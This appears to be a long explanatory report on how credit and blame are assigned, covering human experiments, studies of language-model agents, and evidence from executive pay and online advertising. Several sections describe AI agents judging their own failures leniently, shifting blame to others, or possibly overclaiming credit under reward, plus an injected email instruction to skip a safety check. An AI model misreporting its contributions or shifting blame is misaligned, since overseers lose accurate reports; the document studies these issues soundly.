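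Charles and Kendall gave participants data with this structure but neutral labels: a choice between blue and green, a symbol, and a result that was either on or off. Participants decided how often to choose blue. They earned a dollar if the result was on, minus a penalty that grew with their distance from 50%. Because the colour did not affect the result, 50% was the best answer. Participants decided once from the data alone and again after reading advice. One version described the chain from blue to the symbol to "on" and recommended more blue. Another described a different, equally accurate pattern and recommended more green.

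The researchers ran this experiment with 1,527 people online and 103 university students in a laboratory, most of them graduate students. The online participants chose blue 18 percentage points more often after the first version than after the second, and the laboratory results were similar. On average, participants who saw the chain still chose blue much less often than the 75% expected of someone who fully believed it.

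Some participants probably just followed the advice. To identify them, Charles and Kendall also showed everyone the chain advice next to data that clearly lacked the pattern it described. Even then, 47% of the online participants and 27% of the students moved at least slightly towards the advice. Excluding them hardly changed the main result.

The chain advice worked even when the data showed a real effect in the opposite direction. In another dataset, the result was on two-thirds of the time after green and one-third of the time after blue, so the best policy was to choose blue only 25% of the time. After reading the chain advice, many participants chose blue more than half the time. An earlier version of the experiment, with labels about a manager, an employee and a firm's profits, gave very similar results to the version with neutral labels.

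Small mistakes cost the participants very little, however. In the data where colour made no difference, going from 50% blue to 60% cost less than a cent on average. A committee deciding how to spend 300 million dollars would have much more reason to compare how often costs fell with and without talks, and that comparison is enough to show that the ledger entries are misleading.

When participants saw two conflicting pieces of advice, they usually compromised, making choices between those they made after either piece alone. In a follow-up, 92% gave some probability to both explanations, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory assumes that people adopt one and drop the other. Participants also compromised when one side was accurate. Those who saw the chain advice together with a table of the true frequencies and a recommendation to choose 50% still chose more blue than that on average.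 An accurate audit might therefore weaken a misleading report without cancelling its effect.

### Explanations that people produce themselves

Many participants had made the same mistake before reading any advice. A quarter of the online group started close to 50%, half leaned towards blue and a quarter leaned towards green. The average was 57% blue, compared with 53% when the symbol was unrelated to everything else, which suggests that some people had inferred the false chain from the data by themselves. Those who leaned towards blue hardly reacted to the chain advice, while those who leaned towards green moved 21 points.

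Charles and Kendall then asked new participants to study the data and write advice for others. About half of the advice implied a causal relationship that didn't exist, and about 15% closely resembled the chain. People who wrote advice that resembled the chain made worse choices themselves and misled those who read it.

In *Causal Narratives* (Kendall and Charles, 2022), an earlier version of the same research, writers earned more when later participants rated their advice helpful, and they had to win an auction for the right to share it. Correct advice was the most common, but readers rated the chain advice helpful most often. Some writers of chain advice also bid more than the writers of correct advice.

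Nobody in this part of the research had a reason to mislead anyone. If the purchasing system gave no explanation for a fall in costs, committee members might still credit whatever the system had been doing at the time. If a vendor trained the system to write reports that readers find helpful, the training could favour false causal explanations for the same reason that the participants' ratings did.

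### From the laboratory to a finance committee

None of these experiments used a language model to write the explanations, and none asked people to divide credit between a person and an AI system. Barron and Fries's program came closest. It could find the best-fitting explanation by comparing seven possible dates, while the human advisers had to find theirs by eye. Software could search far more dates and explanations with very little computation. But the investors didn't know which explanation came from the program, so the experiment doesn't show whether people trust an explanation more or less when they know that an AI system wrote it.

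The main experiment took participants 20 to 35 minutes, depending on the condition. They couldn't question the adviser, ask for the company's accounts or find out whether her earlier advice had been right. A finance committee can do all of this, and it might catch a false takeover date by looking up who signed the contracts. It also has more to work with than ten yes-or-no results, although a longer record offers more dates to choose from as well. It knows who sold it the system and what the vendor earns from a reported saving. The disclosure test is the only direct evidence here on whether such knowledge helps, and its investors couldn't follow up their suspicions.

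Professional experience may reduce outcome bias somewhat. Aiyer and colleagues cite one study in which the bias was weaker among senior people, and another in which evaluators showed less of it after first considering the decision-maker's intentions. They also cite research showing that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. Coaches get a new result every few days during the season, while a committee that reviews three-year contracts has far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes and may never find out which explanation of an earlier saving was right.

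## Experiments on how language models assign credit and blame

The people in those experiments judged explanations that other people had written. In the hospital group, the purchasing system might write its own annual report, and the committee might ask a second model to check it. The models could favour themselves or fail to find the true cause in a long record.

### Credit for gains and blame for losses

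In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Each player picks one of nine locations. Locations with more food also carry a higher chance that a predator captures the player, and players have to learn that chance from experience. They forage alone for 120 rounds and then in pairs for 60. A pair forages at the midpoint of its two choices and shares the gain or loss equally. After each round, both players divide responsibility between themselves and their partner on a scale from 0 to 1, assigning credit after a harvest and blame after a capture.

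Both people and agents claimed more credit for harvests than they accepted blame for captures, but the average gap was 0.081 for people and only 0.031 for agents. A person who accepted 50% of the blame for a capture would typically claim about 58% of the credit for a harvest, and an agent would claim about 53%.

The agents also adjusted blame less than people did for who had taken the bigger risk. After a capture, a person who chose a location three steps bolder than their partner's accepts about 20 percentage points more blame than if both had been equally bold, while an agent accepts only about 11 points more. A cautious player's blame falls by the same amounts, so a cautious agent pushes less blame onto its partner than a cautious person does. I hesitate to call this less biased, because the bold player did move the pair towards the predator, so some of the shift that people make is fair.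 The smaller gap between credit and blame is better evidence that the agents favoured themselves less.

All 800 agents ran on a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold. Their answers about responsibility were also a poor guide to how they played. People who gave more weight to their partner's payoff showed a smaller gap between credit and blame, but among agents this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. Okada and colleagues therefore warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

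### The same failure seen from two roles

People who fail tend to blame their circumstances, while onlookers tend to blame the person who failed. Psychologists call this actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for it in language models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures with deliberately unclear causes, such as a timeout that could come from a slow server or from the agent's own settings. Half the records involved a user and an agent, and half involved an agent that planned the work and another that carried it out.

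Each model judged every record twice, prompted once as the agent reflecting on its own failure and once as an outside auditor. Each time, it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent) and an external one (anything else). The table shows how many verdicts per 100 records changed between the two roles. "Lenient" means that the model blamed an external cause when cast as the agent, but blamed the agent when cast as the auditor. "Harsh" means the reverse.

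| Model | User and agent: lenient | User and agent: harsh | Two agents: lenient | Two agents: harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

Every model made lenient changes more often than harsh ones, whereas mere inconsistency would have produced about as many of each. The paper suggests that greater capability reduces the bias without removing it, citing the 5% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both roles in 94 of those 100 cases, which left few cases in which it could have been lenient. In failures between two agents, it was lenient as often as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

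The models hadn't produced any of the work they were judging, so the experiment tests the effect of being told to play a role. Because the records have no right answer, it can't show whether the actor or the auditor was closer to the truth. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that 32 models judging third parties agreed only partly with human judgements of responsibility and blame, and that larger models agreed more.

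Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias* and found that a model often rates an action as safer or more correct when the action appears in its own turn than when a user presents it. Simply telling the model that it had written the action did not produce this effect. The effect was strongest for actions the model had actually just generated.

### Why agents seemed to spare their own company

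In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) studied six agents that handled a product in turn, from certifying the raw material to receiving the finished product in a shop. The six steps belonged to one, three or six companies, depending on the condition. Arslan inserted a defect at one of the first five steps, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. Each agent did its step and filed a report, in which it could raise an alarm and name the step where it thought the defect had entered. GPT-4.1 Mini played all the agents in one set of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another.

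The agents seemed much worse at finding faults that began in their own company:

| Agents | Companies | Correct when the fault began in the agent's own company | Correct when it began in another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3 | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5% | 63.8% |

Comparing faults in an agent's own company with faults in other companies also compares faults at or near the agent's step with faults further away, so the comparison can't by itself show that agents protect their employers. With six companies, a fault in an agent's own company is always at that agent's own step. The agent there finds the defect already present in the material it receives, so it naturally concludes that somebody earlier caused it. An agent further down the chain can blame somebody earlier and be right.

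Arslan separated the effect of ownership from that of distance by looking at the runs in which a single company owned all six steps, so no agent could benefit its employer by blaming another step. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the fault was. Runs with three companies gave nearly the same figures as single-company runs at matching positions (97.6% against 97.7%, 17.3% against 16.4%, and 1.6% against 5.4%), so company boundaries did not explain the differences in accuracy.

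An agent that always blames the first step, regardless of the evidence or who owns the step, can produce the same pattern. GPT-4.1 Mini came close to this, naming the first step in 95% of its verdicts on missing documents. Suppose six companies own one step each, the fault is equally likely to be at any of the first five steps, and every agent from the faulty step onwards raises an alarm and blames step 1. The agent at the faulty step is right only when the fault is at step 1, which is 20% of the time. The later agents are right in 5 of the 15 possible combinations of fault and agent, or 33%. The agents therefore appear to spare their own companies, even though they don't know which company owns which step.

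The same problem can affect any claim of self-serving attribution based on comparing an agent's verdicts on its own work with its verdicts on other people's. Suppose the purchasing system blames suppliers for most shortages, and the committee later finds that the system's own late orders caused half of them. The system may be protecting itself, or every shortage may first appear in its records as a missing delivery, so that anyone with the same records would blame the supplier. The committee could test this by giving those records to a model that had no part in the ordering.

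The studies of roles and of conversation turns avoid this problem because they hold the record or the action fixed and change only how the prompt presents it. In the foraging game, when one partner is bolder, the other is more cautious by the same amount, so differences in position roughly cancel when the researchers average over both. Arslan's result shows that a gap of 45 percentage points can appear without any favouritism, but it doesn't rule out that agents sometimes favour their employer.

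### Auditors that repeat an accusation

Arslan also had a separate model, Qwen3-30B, read the six agents' reports and decide where the defect had entered. In 95% of cases, this auditor named a step that at least one agent had suggested. That worked reasonably well if one of the suggestions was correct. But when the agents were GPT-4.1 Mini, none of them suggested the true step in 59.5% of cases, and in those cases the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five possible steps. When the auditor read the original documents from the same cases instead of the reports, it found the true step 60.3% of the time.

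To see what caused this, Arslan deleted a single line from each report, the one that names the suspected step, and left the agent's observations unchanged:

| Agents | Had any agent suggested the true step? | Auditor correct with the line | Auditor correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
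| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Removing the line raises the auditor's accuracy a lot when the agents are wrong and lowers it less when they are right. By these figures, removing it improves overall accuracy if the agents miss the true step more than about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini missed it far more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed it in 27% of cases, so removing the line barely changed its auditor's overall accuracy.

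More capable auditors had the same weakness. When GPT-4.1 Mini's suggestions were all wrong, GPT-5 found the true step 5% of the time with the line and 28% without it, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it 13.5% of the time with the line and 52.5% without it. The effect was even larger in a second setting, in which six vendors build and test software. Removing correct suggestions did no clear harm in that setting.

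The auditor rarely accused anyone unless an agent had raised an alarm. It made no accusations in 7,996 cases with no defect and no alarm. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini as the agents and in 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these agents was trying to mislead anyone. An agent trying to shift blame could apparently shift a good deal of it with one line if the auditor had little other evidence.

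Arslan originally set out to test whether agents report fewer problems when they share responsibility, and found no support for his preregistered hypothesis. The deletion experiment was exploratory, but he later repeated it with other auditors and in the software setting. He fixed the plans for the stronger auditors and the new setting beforehand, which makes the result more convincing than a single exploratory finding.

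### How benchmarks label the decisive step

Failure-attribution benchmarks test whether models can find the true cause of a failure. They consist of failed runs by teams of AI agents, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best-known is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 with 184 failures.

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) give the Who&When definition of a decisive error in *BLADE*. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps free to change in response. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition is counterfactual, like the subtraction that defines an agent's contribution, but the people labeling the runs usually have to imagine the corrected run.

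In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. The decisive step is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake but missed it, the missed check is the decisive step.

The two definitions can assign responsibility to different agents. Suppose one of the hospitals' agents counts the same crate of gloves twice, a second agent, whose job is to check stock, approves the count, and the wards run out. Under Who&When's definition, the first agent is responsible because correcting its count would have prevented the shortage. Under TraceElephant's, the checker is responsible because the hospitals could still have recovered until the check failed. Who&When's rule is closer to a rule about cause, while TraceElephant's also takes account of duties.

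Experts don't always agree on the labels either. When TraceElephant's annotators first labeled independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. Some answers counted as model errors may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

### How often models find it

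In the original Who&When tests, the best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. A common mistake was to blame the agent nearest the visible failure. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web search that fails because one agent wrote too narrow a query. Existing methods tend to blame the last agent, which only reported that there were no results. The paper's method, which builds a causal graph of the run, identified the decisive step up to 36.2% of the time.

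The table gives more recent results. None of these methods was given the correct answer to the task. Natural failures came from the agents' own mistakes, and inserted failures came from an error that the researchers put into the run.

| Failed runs | Kind of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | Natural | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
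| Who&When, automatically built teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Inserted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Inserted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

The TraceElephant figures are for a model that can search the full record of a run. The other figures are for BLADE, a method that checks how each agent used the information it received from earlier steps. Magentic-One, DyLAN and MetaGPT are ways of organising a team of agents.

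Inserted errors seem easier to find than natural ones, probably because they stand out in an otherwise successful run, whereas a natural failure often contains several mistakes. Inserting an error can also leave traces in the log. Guo and colleagues noticed that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, one log field identified the inserted step. They removed that field before testing, but a study that left it in would have measured how well a model spots an editing mistake. The hospitals' failures would be natural, so the lower figures for natural failures are the better guide.

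Language models assign blame considerably more accurately when they see more of the record. On TraceElephant, the best static method, given the correct answer to the task, identified the step responsible for the failure 30.3% of the time and the responsible agent 65.9% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it did so about 17% and 54% of the time. Letting the method rerun parts of the failed task raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. In the committee's case, even a good auditor with a complete log would usually be wrong about which decision mattered, though it would name the right agent more often.

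### Causes further back in the record

Accuracy also falls as runs get longer. On the Magentic-One runs, BLADE found the inserted step 78.8% of the time when the agents took four to seven steps, but 56.1% when they took more than seven.

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured the distance between cause and outcome. They collected 1,351 records of agents that completed a task, did something unsafe or refused to do so. Each record is a sequence of components, such as a user's instruction, a stored memory or a tool call with its result, and is labeled with the component that mainly caused what the agent finally did.

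They tested two simple methods that both use the probability a language model assigns to the final behaviour. The leave-one-out method deletes each component in turn and identifies as the cause the one whose removal makes the behaviour least likely. The incremental method reveals the record piece by piece and identifies as the cause the piece that raises the probability most. The table shows how often each method ranked the true cause first.

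| Behaviour | Method | Cause immediately before it | Cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Leave-one-out | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Unsafe action | Incremental | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | Leave-one-out | 94.6% | 44.6% |
| Refusal | Incremental | 18.0% | 12.7% |

Both methods did worse with distant causes, and the better one lost about half its accuracy. For completed tasks the drop was larger, from 100% to 12% with leave-one-out, but the 100% means little because the only components before the action in those cases were the system's instructions and the user's request.

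One likely reason for the drop is that agents copy information forward. Suppose a supplier's email contains an instruction to skip a safety check, and the purchasing system copies it into its plan. Deleting the email then changes little, because the plan still contains the instruction. As with the overpayment and the influenza winter, there are several causes, each sufficient on its own. Longer distances also tend to come with more components to choose from, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of distance, much as the "own company" figures didn't isolate the effect of loyalty.

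"Further back" means only two or more components before the behaviour, and the largest distance is 23. A contract that the purchasing system signed in its first month could be many thousands of entries back by the end of the third year. The methods tested are also simpler than asking a capable model to read the record, and language models helped write the labels. Still, if attribution gets noticeably harder over a few steps in a complete log, there is little reason to expect it to be easy over three years in which most outside events leave no entry.

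### Bias or strategy

A model may judge itself leniently regardless of what it stands to gain, which is a problem for the committee but a fairly predictable one. A model is acting strategically if its attributions change with what earns it a reward. It might then readily blame itself in one case and the supplier in the next, depending on which verdict earned more reward, and correcting for its average leniency would not fix this.

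The experiments on self-favouring don't show whether models favour themselves out of bias or strategy, because the models had nothing to gain from their verdicts. The foraging agents shared their rewards equally regardless of what they wrote about responsibility. The actor-observer experiment and Arslan's supply chain offered no reward for getting credit or avoiding blame.

But training can change a model's attributions. Li and colleagues built a second test in which an agent answers questions from evidence that another component has retrieved. When the agent failed, the cause was external if the evidence was incomplete, and the agent's own reasoning if it was complete. They trained a small model on such cases, rewarding it for the format of its reasoning, for naming the correct cause and for answering correctly. On financial questions, the trained model named the correct cause 71% of the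 time, compared with 55% for the best untrained model they tested, and it was lenient to itself in 5.4% of cases. Without the reward for naming the correct cause, it was lenient to itself in 16.8% of cases.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of attribution, in which a model must say whether a user's suggestion influenced its answer. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training raised one small model's score from 0.49 to 0.86.

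These studies trained models to make accurate attributions. None of the studies in this section rewarded a model for receiving credit and then measured whether its attributions changed, so there is no direct evidence on whether such a reward would change them. I expect it would also have an effect, since training strengthens whatever it rewards, but the size of the effect could depend heavily on how well the judge checks the claims.

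Some systems already give models an incentive to overstate their contributions. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025), a team of models answers a question, and a judge model reads their messages and estimates how much each one contributed. Each model's share of the team's reward depends on that estimate. A model that exaggerated its contribution might get a larger share, and Arslan's results suggest that a judge could accept the exaggeration. A similar concern arises when a developer asks its models to rate their own share of its research.

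### An experiment that would separate them

An experiment could simulate the hospital group, with a team of agents buying supplies for three simulated years. The researchers control the prices, weather and epidemics, and save the random numbers that generate them. At the end, one agent writes a report that divides the saving between itself, the other agents and outside events. A judge model reads the report and the log, then awards credit.

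The researchers can calculate the true contributions by rerunning the three years. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes a suitable method based on the Shapley value. It replays a run with some agents replaced by a simple default and averages over different combinations of agents. However, *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that removing an agent whose messages others read changes what they see, which biases the estimate of the removed agent's credit, and more reruns don't fix this. The researchers would therefore do better to swap in a plausible alternative purchase with a matching message than to leave a gap.

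Suppose a rerun shows that the agent saved 3 million dollars and falling prices saved 15 million. If the agent claims 12 million, it has overclaimed by 9 million. The researchers would compare this error across four versions of the model, which differ in what the training rewards:

- a fixed amount, whatever the report says
- more reward for more credit from the judge
- more reward for less credit from the judge
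- more reward for a claim closer to the true contribution

Training would change only the agent's report, not its purchasing decisions. The agent couldn't improve the outcome, so any extra credit would have to come from steering attribution. If overclaiming rose in the second version and fell in the third, the reward would have caused the change. If all four versions overclaimed by the same amount, the models would have a bias that doesn't respond to reward.

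Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the model was reasoning about its reward, because training could have given it a habit of overclaiming. To check, the researchers could tell the trained models that nobody will use the next report to set rewards. A model that overclaims to get the reward then has a reason to stop, while one with a habit would probably continue. They could also tell an untrained model the reward rule and see whether its report changes at once. A habit and a deliberate strategy would cost the committee the same in undeserved bonuses, but only the strategy is likely to disappear during an audit.

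To avoid the problem that affected the "own company" figures, the same model should also write a report on the same three years from another agent's position, and one as an outsider with the same log. If the outsider overclaims for the agent just as much, the log is misleading and the agent isn't favouring itself.

The rule for sharing credit could also matter. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares three rules for teams of models that report findings. The first gives each member full reward for every correct finding it reports, even if another member reported it too. The second gives every member the team's overall reward. The third splits the reward for a shared finding among the members who reported it and penalizes members for their own wrong claims. If the judge relied on the agents' own accounts of who found what, only the third rule would reward an agent for denying a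 teammate's contribution.

Suppose overclaiming varies between reports with a standard deviation of 20% of the total saving, and the reward shifts the average by 5% of the saving. A modest sample of about 256 reports per version would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, since one run might by chance produce a model that overclaims more than usual. They could then vary the simulated delay and the size of the price swings. If delay makes attribution easier to steer, the rewarded versions should overclaim more at longer delays, and the judge should miss it more often because a good purchase is harder to tell from a lucky year.

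## Field evidence from executives, advertising and estimated baselines

In a simulated hospital group, researchers could calculate what each agent contributed. Company boards, advertisers and regulators have to pay for results without being able to do this. In some cases, somebody later estimated how much the paid party had contributed, and the estimate was often far below the credit it had received.

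### Executives and the price of oil

Crude oil prices strongly affect an oil company's profits, but its chief executive can't control those prices. For example, when Saudi Arabia decided to raise production at the end of 1985, the price fell sharply for every American producer. Under Holmstrom's informativeness principle, a board should remove the effect of the oil price before deciding what the chief executive has earned.

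Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether boards filter luck out of chief executives' pay. They estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price alone would predict, then measured how pay responded to that predicted part. Suppose a company's profits rise by 50 million dollars in a year when the oil price alone would have raised them by 40 million. A board that filters out luck would base the chief executive's raise on the other 10 million. If her pay rises with the 40 million as well, the board is paying for luck.

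They applied this method to the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. They also studied 792 large companies from many industries between 1984 and 1991, using two other measures of luck. These were exchange rates, which affect how much import competition a company faces, and the average performance of the rest of the company's industry. The table shows how much a chief executive's total pay rose when shareholders' wealth rose by 1%, with standard errors in brackets.

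| Measure of luck | Rise in pay for any 1% gain | Rise in pay for a lucky 1% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.38% (0.03) | 0.35% (0.17) |
| Exchange rates | 0.31% (0.03) | 0.57% (0.23) |
| Industry average | 0.25% (0.02) | 0.29% (0.19) |

Pay responded about as much to a dollar that came from luck as to any other dollar. The estimates for luck are less precise, and they don't rule out a zero response to industry luck. But when Bertrand and Mullainathan used accounting profits instead of shareholders' wealth, the response to luck was statistically significant for all three measures. Salaries and bonuses also followed luck. Boards have discretion over both, so they were rewarding luck even where they could easily have excluded it.

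*Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (Davis and Hausman, 2018) found the same pattern in later data. Across 78 American oil and gas producers over 24 years, a 10% rise in the oil price went with a 2% rise in executives' pay. Their shorter account, *As Luck Would Have It*, adds that the same rise in the oil price raised the companies' market value by 9.9%, and that cash bonuses and long-term incentives were the most sensitive parts of pay. The effect remained when they allowed for the companies' spending on capital and labour, which makes it less likely that executives earned the extra money by working harder when prices were high.

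These 78 companies all faced the same 24 years of oil prices, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The same is true of the 200 hospital groups, which all buy gloves in one world market.

### Good luck, bad luck and reasons to pay for either

Davis and Hausman also found that pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down. The executives therefore got credit for good luck and escaped some of the blame for bad luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found a hint of this asymmetry in their oil data. Average pay and the oil price moved in the same direction in 12 of 17 years, and in the other five, pay rose although the price fell.

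The asymmetry may not hold more widely. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, looked for it among large American companies from 1992 to 2014. A researcher has to make at least 17 choices to run this test, such as how to separate luck from skill and which companies to count as peers. Daniel and colleagues tried over 200 combinations, and fewer than 3% of their estimates showed a statistically significant asymmetry at the 10% level, which is no more than chance would produce. They could reproduce the earlier finding, but it vanished in data from 2002 onwards and after small changes to the method. Ning, Zhong and Chen (2024), in *CEO compensation risk and pay for luck asymmetry*, do find an asymmetry, which shrank after American rules on executive pay began to change in 2006. The evidence that companies pay executives for luck is therefore much stronger than the evidence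 that they protect executives' pay from bad luck.

Paying for luck can also make sense. In April 2018 the chief executive of Persimmon, a British housebuilder, received a bonus of £75 million, which critics attributed largely to a government scheme that had raised house prices and sales. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* (Vikander, 2018) argues that such bonuses can help a company when its luck is likely to last. Companies often promise bonuses informally and could later refuse to pay them. A company that expects several more good years has more to lose if its chief executive leaves over an unpaid bonus, so she can trust its promise and has more reason to work for the bonus. In the American data that Vikander and his co-authors analysed, pay followed luck more closely at companies whose luck was more persistent.

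Another defence is that good years raise an executive's market value, so the company has to pay more to keep her. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little support for this, since chief executives were no more likely to leave when their industry was doing well. Amore and Schwenen (2022) found more support in *Hiring Lucky CEOs*. Of 4,210 chief executives who left large American companies, 119 went on to run another company in the same database. Luck made such a move more likely and raised the executive's pay in the new job.

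But the companies that hired lucky chief executives then performed worse than those that hired less lucky ones. If this result is right, a board that matches an outside offer may be acting sensibly in a market that mistakes luck for talent. The result is based on only 119 people, who were not randomly assigned to their new companies. For the hospitals, the result is a reason not to treat a vendor's high price or long customer list as independent evidence that its system saves money.

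Executives could collect this pay without anyone hiding anything, because oil prices are public and any board could have looked them up. Bertrand and Mullainathan suspect that some chief executives gain control over how their pay is set. As evidence, they report that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by between 23% and 33%. This doesn't show whether those executives argued for credit they knew they hadn't earned, or whether weak boards simply paid more in good years. The researchers could detect the pattern because they had published pay figures for many companies and a measure of luck that no single executive could influence.

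### Why automated bidders chase likely buyers

Online advertisers get results within days rather than years, but they still have to decide which ad deserves credit for a sale. A common rule is last-touch attribution, which gives all the credit to the last ad the shopper saw or clicked before buying. It doesn't account for what the shopper would have done without the ad.

Suppose a shoe company can show an ad to regular customers or to new ones:

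| Per 100 people | Regular customers | New customers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales without the ad | 10 | 1 |
| Sales with the ad | 11 | 4 |
| Sales credited to the ad | 11 | 4 |
| Sales caused by the ad | 1 | 3 |

If each sale earns the company $10, a bidder paid on credited sales will offer up to $1.10 to show one ad to a regular customer and up to 40 cents to show it to a new one. The ad is actually worth 10 cents for the regular customer and 30 cents for the new one. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) recommends never paying more for an ad than it adds to gross profit, and crediting each ad only with the share of sales it caused. That share is 1/11 for regular customers and 3/4 for new ones.

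Software places these bids in automatic auctions, and developers have usually trained it on last-touch credit. *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (2017) reports that when a shopper clicked several ads before buying, earlier bidding models counted the last click as a success and the others as failures. A model trained this way learns to find moments shortly before a purchase. This doesn't require any information about the advertiser's interest in extra sales, or any intent to mislead.

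A bidder that brings in extra sales can get less credit than its rivals. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes a test of a bidder that based its bids on how much an ad would raise the chance of a sale. It brought the advertiser more sales, but last-touch attribution credited more sales to competing bidders that targeted likely buyers. An advertiser that kept only the bidder with the most credit would have dropped the one that increased its sales more.

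### What happened when eBay switched off its ads

The online marketplace eBay was spending heavily on paid search, the ads that appear beside ordinary search engine results. People who click these ads are often already looking for something to buy, so clicks and purchases would be correlated even if the ads had no effect. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, used experiments at eBay to separate the ads' effect from this correlation.

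They began with searches that included the name "eBay". In March 2012 the company stopped buying ads for these searches on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost ad clicks came back through free links in the ordinary search results, so eBay had been paying almost entirely for visits it would have received anyway.

For other searches, such as those for a type of shoe or guitar, the researchers switched off ads in a randomly chosen 30% of regions in the United States for about two months. They compared sales there with sales in regions where the ads stayed on. The effect of the ads on total sales was too small to distinguish from zero. A simple analysis of the company's past spending and sales had implied a return of over 4,100%. The experimental estimate was −63% (95% interval −124% to −3%), meaning eBay got back about 37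 cents for every dollar it spent.

The ads influenced new and infrequent users, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent users, who would have bought just as much without the ads. The result covers short-term sales at a very well-known company, and an unknown shop might gain much more from the same ads.

eBay and the search engines had accurate records of who clicked and who bought, but none of them could observe what the same people would have bought without the ads, so an error this large could arise without deceit. eBay found the error only because it could turn ads off in some regions, had sales figures for every region whether or not anyone clicked, and was willing to risk losing sales for two months.

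### Planting evidence of a contribution

eBay also paid commissions to affiliates, websites that sent it customers. When a visitor clicked an affiliate's link, eBay stored a small file called a cookie in the visitor's browser. If the visitor later bought something, the cookie told eBay whom to pay.

Some affiliates used cookie stuffing, in which a web page secretly places a tracking cookie in the browser of anyone who opens it, without a click. Many of those people later shopped at eBay for their own reasons, and the affiliate collected a commission. The sales were real and eBay recorded them correctly, but the cookies falsely indicated that the affiliates had caused them.

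Shawn Hogan, whose company was eBay's largest affiliate, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 over such a scheme and later received a five-month prison sentence. According to a 2013 *Business Insider* account, eBay investigated its affiliates by placing an invisible image on its own site that a genuine visitor's browser would load. Browsers with planted cookies mostly failed to load it. eBay could catch the fraud because it controlled the site and the affiliates didn't know about the test.

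Both the affiliate and the automated bidder received credit for people who would have bought anyway. The affiliate deliberately planted false evidence, while the bidder only repeated what had earned credit before. A search for planted cookies would have found nothing wrong with eBay's search ads, but switching off the affiliate's pages in some regions could have exposed the cookie stuffing too, because sales would have hardly changed.

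### Using experiments to correct the credit

Recent data from TikTok show a similar gap. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of new users that TikTok's attribution system credited to paid ads with the number that experiments showed the ads had brought in. In the eight comparisons the paper reports in detail, the system overstated the ads' effect by 179% to 334%. At the low end, it credited the ads with 279 new users for every 100 they added, so about 64% of the credited users would have come anyway. At the high end, 77% would have.

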